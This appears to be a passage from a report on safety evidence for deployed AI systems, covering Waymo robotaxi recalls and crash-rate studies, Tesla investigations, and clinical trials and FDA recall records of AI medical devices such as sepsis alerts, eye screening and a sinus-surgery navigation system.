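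The Ford crashes fit the management view least well. Ford could have limited the speed or stopped short glances from resetting the alert, and the NTSB faults it for allowing drivers to switch off automatic emergency braking. But these measures would not have improved the car's ability to detect a stationary vehicle at 75 mph in the dark. The human backup depended on another perception system, the camera that monitored the driver, and in the Philadelphia crash that camera could not recognise the driver's distraction.

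## Recalls and crash records of driverless fleets

The records of a large fleet can help show how often similar failures occur and whether a repair prevents them, unlike the investigation of a single accident. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading fleet of driverless taxis in the United States. It must report defects and crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

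Waymo owns its cars and updates them wirelessly, so it has often finished the repair before it files a recall. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that federal law still requires the filing. The recall in that article, in May 2025, followed at least seven low-speed crashes into chains, gates and similar barriers. The table lists the five recalls since then.

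| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Software update, November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into flood water | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway work zones | Software update, June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Still in development, no freeway trips |
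| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after an officer had stopped them | Software update, September to November 2026 |

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the figure of 4,488. The Machine Record, an online register of robot incidents, mentions a report that gives 3,871 instead. The June recall had the same number, so someone may have copied it from there.

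### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from the news and opened an investigation in October.

Waymo explains the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it had to file with NHTSA. Its cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on to make room. The feature for making room predated the release and had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo does not state which parts it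 had trained on data, but such predictions usually come from a learned component.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It updated every car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses.

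The violations continued. By 5 December, the Austin school district had counted 20 and Atlanta's schools six, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported totals of 23 and nine by late January. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. It did so because most of the reported incidents had occurred after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

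The repair did not end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. Even if the update had halved the weekly number of violations, more would have occurred after it than in the two months before. To tell whether violations became rarer, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period. Waymo has publicly said only that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week.

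At least one later violation had a different cause, an error by a human remote assistant. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car's software sent a query to the assistant, who was in Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was loading.

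### A flood the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood then swept the car away, as Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports.

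Failure to detect the hazard therefore cannot explain this accident. Slowing down makes sense for many uncertain hazards, because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors time to collect more data. It helps much less in deep water, which can float a car even at low speed.

A designer has to decide how likely danger must be before the car stops. Suppose, with invented figures, that a needless stop does 1 unit of harm, through delay and the small risk of being hit from behind, and that driving into deep water does 200. If the probability of deep water is p, driving on does 200p units of harm on average, so the car should stop whenever p is above about 0.5%. A car that stops only when p is at least 50% will drive into water with an estimated 40% chance of being too deep, even if that estimate is sound.

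Waymo has not published its rule. Better perception might still have helped, because a camera shows only the surface of the water, and a more accurate estimate of its depth might have triggered a stop.

Waymo's first repair narrowed the operational design domain without changing this decision. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. In its reply to the filing, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a remedy and required an amended report. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The new limits had apparently not kept every car away from floods.

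### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

The first reported entries into freeway work zones came the following April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars had driven past signs marking the ramps as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the work zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

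Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that his robotaxi sped up despite construction signs and lights, and that police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Cars with identical software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place until someone intervenes, whereas human drivers who miss a sign mostly do so one at a time. The 13 entries may therefore come from only a few closures, and a week without incidents may mean only that the cars did not encounter the kind of closure they mishandle.

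Waymo's software update in June improved the recognition of work zones and gave them a higher priority. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a work zone. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June. According to Rivers, however, Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from all freeways on 11 November because of two incidents, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that they had again entered construction zones despite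 an earlier restriction and corrective measures. It will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its repairs work.

Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states, but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. It stresses that the work-zone entries caused no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) quotes the company as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo filed a new recall for closed lanes, which it attributes to unusual circumstances, so it may regard the autumn incidents as a different fault from the one it repaired in June.

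### An officer out of sight

The second November recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026. A Waymo stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer and the junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives this sequence, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms its outline.

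The car had evidently recognized the signal, since it stopped, but it apparently did not keep applying the command once the officer was out of view. Most of the cars in Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign study stored a sign after it left view, but an officer's command is harder to store because it does not end at a fixed place. If the officer walks away, a car that stores the command for too long will block the junction.

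### Why a software repair is hard to check

When cars are recalled for a weak airbag inflator, engineers can test the replacement, NHTSA can count the cars that have received it, and the new part does not change how the brakes or steering behave. In all three Waymo filings, the estimated share of vehicles with the defect is 100%, because every car ran the same software. Waymo could show within weeks that every car had received an update, but it is much harder to show that an update works, because even the faulty cars behaved correctly most of the time.

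A developer can replay recorded encounters to confirm that the new software waits for the bus, but this covers only situations the fleet has already met. New encounters take time to collect. If, for example, the old software passed one stopped bus in 2,000 and the update is meant to reduce this to one in 20,000 (invented figures), showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 encounters without a violation. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take 20 weeks, or about half a school year, and Waymo would probably release further updates in the meantime.

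Updates can also create faults in other parts of a system. The school-bus problem arose this way, when new and possibly better predictions triggered an older feature at the wrong moment. Making cars more likely to wait for a bus could also make them slower to clear the way for an ambulance. Conventional software has this problem too, but engineers can trace which functions a changed line affects. After retraining a network, they have to test all its behaviour again.

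The same violation can have several causes. If NHTSA finds that remote assistants gave wrong answers in many of the later school-bus incidents, the November update may have repaired the fault that Waymo described without making children at the bus stop any safer. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the query is meant to identify these causes.

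A restriction is easier to verify than a change in behaviour. Position logs show whether a car has been on a freeway, so California can enforce its ban without knowing anything about Waymo's networks. However, Waymo loses trips because of the ban.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The evidence suggests that Waymo's cars have a recurring problem with traffic rules but crash much less often than human drivers. Both can be true because crash statistics do not include cars that pass a school bus without hitting anyone.

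The most detailed published comparison with human drivers is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers driving without a person at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025.

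The researchers divided the number of Waymo's crashes by the miles driven. They used police records and traffic estimates to calculate the same rate for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. They adjusted the human rate to account for crashes not reported to police and for Waymo driving more in some parts of a city than in others. They counted crashes regardless of who caused them.

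Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries were 85% less frequent, but this figure is less certain because such crashes are rare. According to Potter, Waymo now claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

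Critics can point out that Waymo chose the method and employs the researchers. The correction for unreported crashes is an obvious place to look for bias, because it raises the human rate. The usual estimate is that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so the correction divides the human rate by 0.68. If Waymo's reduction of 82% includes this correction, its rate is 18% of the corrected human rate and

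0.18 / 0.68 ≈ 26%

of the uncorrected one. The reduction would still be 74% without any correction, so this choice does not decide the result.

NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The two sources are not fully independent, since Timothy B. Lee, who runs the newsletter, also wrote an Ars Technica article on the subject. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because the company put more cars on the road.

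Another objection is that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars without automatic brakes, so beating it does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober person in a new car. The average is still the right comparison for a city that wants fewer injuries, since robotaxis replace trips by all kinds of drivers. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses the objection by also comparing Waymo with recent car models that have modern safety equipment. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, and its advantage over the recent models was almost as large.

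A more serious limit is that the study excludes freeways. Waymo's public freeway service began after the study period, so the study provides no evidence about freeway work zones, where a crash at full speed could kill several people. The record on deaths is also short. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have reached about 240 million miles by mid-November 2026, and probably more because it has grown. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death just to show that it matches human drivers.

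### The collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica and hurried across the street between two vehicles in a queue. An empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the Waymo. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), written five days after the collision, instead describes her running out from behind a double-parked SUV.

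Waymo presents the case as a success. In a statement that Blad quotes, it said the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Braking slightly earlier is enough to produce the difference between the two speeds. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², the human starts about a quarter of a second after the Waymo. An automated system can easily react that much sooner if its computations finish on time.

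But the comparison assumes a speed of 17 mph, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. The distance a car needs to slow down depends on the difference between the squares of its speeds. The Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph, and 17² − 6² = 253. Stopping from 15 mph takes only 15² = 225 in the same units. A car that began braking at the same point from 15 mph would have stopped before it reached her.

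The Waymo was not exceeding the 25 mph limit, and a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school with children nearby, and what it did after the impact. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and do not yet include a probable cause. In November 2026, The Straits Times still listed both investigations without reporting a result.

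### Tesla

Most Teslas with automated driving still depend on a driver who watches the road, so their record also reflects what the driver did. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers who use Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes and finding at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. At the same time, the agency opened a recall query because cars with the new software had also crashed. This repair was also difficult to check because it had to change how drivers behaved as well as how the software did.

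NHTSA has also investigated Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that drivers must supervise. One investigation, begun in October 2024, concerns four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Another, begun in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as driving through red lights. It is based on 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

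Tesla's robotaxis have a much shorter record than Waymo's. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, one day after it launched in Austin. Opening an investigation does not mean the agency has found the company at fault.

These figures are not enough to rank the two companies. A driver supervising a Tesla can take over in time to prevent a crash that an empty Waymo would have had. The number of reports also depends on how many cars are on the road and how easily each company learns of a crash.

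### What the records omit

In its closing report on Autopilot, NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or a similar device had fired. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported US crashes, so a manufacturer may not know about many of the crashes its system was involved in, as with Ford's BlueCruise. Waymo has more complete information about its fleet because it owns and monitors every car.

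A 2021 standing order requires companies to report crashes to NHTSA, but it does not cover every traffic violation. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations in Austin. A city without such cameras would probably have recorded far fewer.

Even a detailed crash report can leave out the reason for a crash. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's report on a collision in Austin in May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic. This is probably the crash behind the hand-signal recall, although the day is blacked out. Waymo describes the car stopping, waiting for cross traffic to clear and entering the junction, but does not mention an officer who had stopped the car and then disappeared from view. That explanation became public only with the recall, six months later. In its 2025 reports on robotaxi crashes in Austin, Tesla withheld the whole description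 as confidential business information.

The Austin report has entries for speed, weather, road type, airbags, injuries, the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain (it was). It has no entries for computation time, sensor data dropped by the software or suspected attacks. A company could mention these in the description, but no entry prompts it to.

Waymo left the line for the cause of the defect blank in all three recall filings, and its explanations elsewhere in the forms do not mention late computations or attacks. A phrase such as "failing to recognize the construction zone" could describe a network that never recognised the cones or one that recognised them half a second too late. A car at 65 mph travels 14.5 metres in that time. The public filings do not show which happened, though Waymo may well be able to tell from its internal logs.

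Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious attack on the neural network of a car in ordinary use, but researchers have fooled production cars in tests. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab used three small stickers on the ground to make a Tesla on Autopilot steer towards the oncoming lane.

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This was the closest thing to a real-world attack, and it required no knowledge of neural networks. The public knows about it because the protesters posted videos of themselves. A crash caused by a secretly altered sign would probably look like any other crash in the reports.

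## Clinical studies and recall records of medical devices

To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, researchers had to estimate how often people crash on the same streets. Medical researchers can often compare more directly, by showing the same image to a network and a specialist or by randomly assigning patients to care with or without AI.

Most of these studies concern diagnosis support, such as marking a suspicious spot on an X-ray, where deadlines are loose and a doctor decides what to do with the result. Even a correct mark doesn't help if the doctor ignores it. The American Medical Association advises against letting AI operate without a professional's oversight (Healthcare Brew, 2025).

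However, doctors do not check AI output fully independently. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rates were 80% and 20%.

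Other devices guide or carry out treatment. A surgical navigation system shows the position of an instrument's tip on a scan of the patient, and the surgeon acts on this at once. If the tip moves at 20 millimetres per second and the display lags by 0.2 seconds, the tip is 4 millimetres from where the screen shows it. An automated insulin pump adjusts the dose every few minutes without anyone approving each change. A late or wrong output from such devices can injure the patient before anyone has time to question it.

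### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can blind patients if nobody detects it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the images to an eye doctor, who typically replied within one or two weeks if the eyes had looked normal to the nurse.

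Google equipped 11 clinics with a neural network for detecting diabetic retinopathy. The network had detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy in earlier tests and could in principle return a result within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed the nurses who used it at work and interviewed them. A parallel study measured its accuracy.

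The system rejected more than a fifth of the images because they fell below a quality threshold. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The rejection rule works like a runtime monitor, because it stops the network from classifying a poor image and passes the case to a human. But the patient then had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which is difficult without a car or time off work. Nurses believed that some of the rejected images showed healthy eyes.

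Slow internet connections also delayed the screening, because the neural network ran on a remote server. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours. A faster neural network would have made little difference. The wait was not dangerous in itself, but a clinic that screens fewer people a day finds fewer who need treatment.

The parallel study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), gave a much more favourable result. It followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists who checked the same images. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

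Google's system has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025). The paper warns that accuracy can change after deployment if clinics photograph eyes differently, recalibrate their cameras or see different patients, which are all forms of distribution shift. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) notes that research on poor images is still lacking, since many studies test only on good ones.

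Some eye-screening systems no longer need a doctor to review the image on the spot. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first, IDx-DR, in 2018. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls exceptional. Three such systems now have FDA clearance, according to Retinal Physician. They decide only whether to refer a patient to a specialist, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, but a missed case may go unnoticed until the next screening.

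### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic, which sells patient-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model is hospital software rather than an embedded device, and it uses a simpler statistical method than a neural network. But its behaviour is derived from data, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it thoroughly.

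*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The study measured how often a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. This measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The study found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

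Epic's sepsis prediction model raised alerts for 6,971 stays, including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis. It missed the other 1,709, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Epic disputed the findings. One of the researchers replied that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently and that Epic's definition, based on billing codes, was imprecise (the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

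Another problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so she learns nothing new from a high score after the order, even if it is correct. In the Michigan study, the model generated alerts for only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits. The new version was better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. For the table, the researchers chose the alert threshold at each site so that the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

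| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold (0 to 100) | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold, the model would catch far fewer than 60% of sepsis cases there, so each hospital has to test the model on its own patients. The model's AUROC is highest at MetroHealth, but its share of correct alerts is not, because sepsis is rarer there. Of 10,000 visits in the analysis, about 180 involve sepsis, and the model catches 108 of them. It also raises false alerts for about 4% of the other 9,820 visits, or 393, so even this low false-alarm rate produces more than three false alerts for each correct one.

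When the new version was right, it typically raised the alert 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths, so a lead of several hours could save lives. But Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the predictions reduced deaths. They also excluded 10 to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because these patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, which means the model cannot warn anyone about them in time.

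In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

### A breast-screening trial with 106,000 women

Some of the strongest evidence in favour of medical AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every X-ray. With AI, a network first rated each X-ray from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10, with suspicious areas marked by the network. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back.

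Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Radiologists had 44% fewer X-rays to read, and false alarms rose only from 1.4% to 1.5%. The women were randomly assigned to the two groups, so differences in age or health are unlikely to explain the results.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, so finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, usually after the woman notices a lump. Some of these are cancers that the earlier screening missed. Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, which is 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial is good evidence that the procedure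 did not miss many more dangerous cancers, but weaker evidence that it missed fewer.

The result applies to one network in a well-organised screening programme with experienced radiologists. Few other devices have comparable evidence. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), most AI devices on the US market were cleared through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Manufacturers do not have to test such a device on patients first.

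### Recalls after clearance

Recall records cover many more devices than clinical trials do. A medical device recall often means a correction or a software update, and the device may stay in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3%).

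Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. Adjusting for each device's age still shows more risk early on, with about 3.4% of devices recalled in their first year and another 3.1% over the next two years combined.

Manufacturers attributed 109 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to delayed or lost functions, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical hazards. An "AI-enabled device" can be an entire scanner with one learned component, so these figures count failures in any part of the machine. A neural network is unlikely to cause a biochemical hazard, and even a measurement error may come from a faulty sensor.

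Devices whose public FDA summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. Better testing might have caught their faults before sale, but companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways. Lee and colleagues could see only what the summaries reported, and they could not count software updates that companies did not label as recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew that the FDA could not confirm the study's numbers.

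Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with a different statistical method in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Their data end in August 2024, slightly earlier than the older paper's. They counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
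| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information on a study | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software and hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Devices without a clinical study were recalled three times as often as those with one, but most of this difference disappears when the researchers adjust for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with its own hardware and no reported problems, they estimate a one-year recall risk of 3.7% (1.2 to 12.7%) with a study and 4.9% (1.6 to 16.8%) without, and these margins of error overlap almost completely. This analysis therefore supports clinical validation less strongly than the one by Lee and colleagues.

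The difference between software alone and devices that combine software with hardware is much clearer. After adjustment, the combined devices had about 4.5 times the recall risk, with a margin of error from 1.9 to 10.7. They most resemble the embedded systems in cars and robots, but their higher risk need not come from AI, since motors, batteries and connectors can also fail.

Ren and colleagues also classified the problems reported for each device. Among recalled devices, the most common problems concerned use, such as staff not using the software as the manufacturer expected. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use devices outside their original settings. A car has a similar problem outside its operational design domain, but its manufacturer can at least program it not to operate there.

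### Injuries in sinus surgery

TruDi is a navigation system for operations on the sinuses, the air-filled spaces behind the nose and forehead. The bone between one sinus and the carotid artery, which supplies the brain, can be less than a millimetre thick. In 2021, the company Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi now used machine learning.

In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compared the reports that the FDA had received before and after AI was added to TruDi. In about three years on the market without AI, TruDi was the subject of seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In the roughly four years since, the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, which described at least ten injured people. Most of the injuries allegedly occurred after TruDi showed surgeons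 the wrong position for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked brain fluid through the nose, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients have sued, and one alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. *Incident 1436* in the AI Incident Database also records the first stroke case as an allegation that the companies deny.

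Reports per year rose about ninefold, from 2.7 to 25, but Reuters does not give the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation did not change. Serious injuries also happen in sinus surgery without AI. If they happened in one of every 1,000 operations (an invented figure), surgeons could expect ten injuries in 10,000 operations even with a perfect navigation system.

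The FDA cautions that its reports often lack detail and that several may describe the same event. News of a lawsuit can also prompt people to report older cases, while many real malfunctions are never reported to the agency. Nor does a report establish the cause of a problem. At least 16 reports alleged that the AI in Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. After reviewing them, Medtronic concluded that the device had missed only one, and it attributed some of the others to the way data were displayed. Medtronic's review is no more independent than Integra's statement, but the reports alone are not enough to determine whether its conclusion is correct.

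Acclarent described the learned component of TruDi as software that recognises parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Showing the position of an instrument is a different task, which depends on sensors and on aligning the scan with the patient's head. If the screen showed an instrument in the wrong place, the cause may have been a sensor, the alignment or a change to the ordinary software made at the same time as the AI update.

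Investigators could narrow this down with the system's logs, if they record the instrument positions, the alignment error and whether the AI functions were on. Comparing injury rates for similar operations with and without these functions would also help. A court order keeps some of the evidence in the lawsuits from the public. Even with these gaps, the sharp rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, and the main purpose of such a database is to prompt investigations.

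### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that improves a network after clearance may need a new FDA review for each significant change. To avoid this, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may make the planned changes without another application. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

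Under the guidance, a plan should have three parts. The first describes the planned changes in detail. The second is a protocol for how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the network, and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. A change outside the plan may need a new submission, and the device must keep its intended use.

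For example, the maker of an eye-screening system might plan to retrain its network for a second type of camera. The protocol could require tests on 2,000 new patients, a detection rate of at least 87% and no loss of accuracy with the original camera. If the new version fails, the company must not release it. A plan to "improve performance with new data" would be too vague, because the FDA could not tell in advance how the device would change.

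Unlike most software updates for driverless cars, such a change has a pass mark that a regulator has seen beforehand. The tests still have to be sound. Suppose a version that is slightly too inaccurate has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company trains ten such versions and tests them all, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The protocol therefore needs fresh test data or a limit on the number of attempts, and the FDA needs reviewers who notice when a protocol has neither. According to Reuters, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a key FDA unit were laid off or left in early 2025. The health department replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

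### Late answers and attacks

The clinical studies mostly test safety in the narrow sense of whether the output is correct and what people do with it. They contain little about computing time, partly because a few seconds rarely matter in diagnosis. The delays in the Thai clinics came from the internet connection. In the recall study by Lee and colleagues, the category for delayed or lost functions covers 44 recalls and about 756,000 units, but it does not separate late answers from missing ones. A clinical study of accuracy would miss a slowdown like the one in the bench test of a medical image classifier.

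Delays could matter much more for navigation systems and insulin pumps, but the public evidence on TruDi does not show how quickly its display followed the instrument. If the displayed position trailed the instrument by a few millimetres, the delay would look to the surgeon exactly like a position error.

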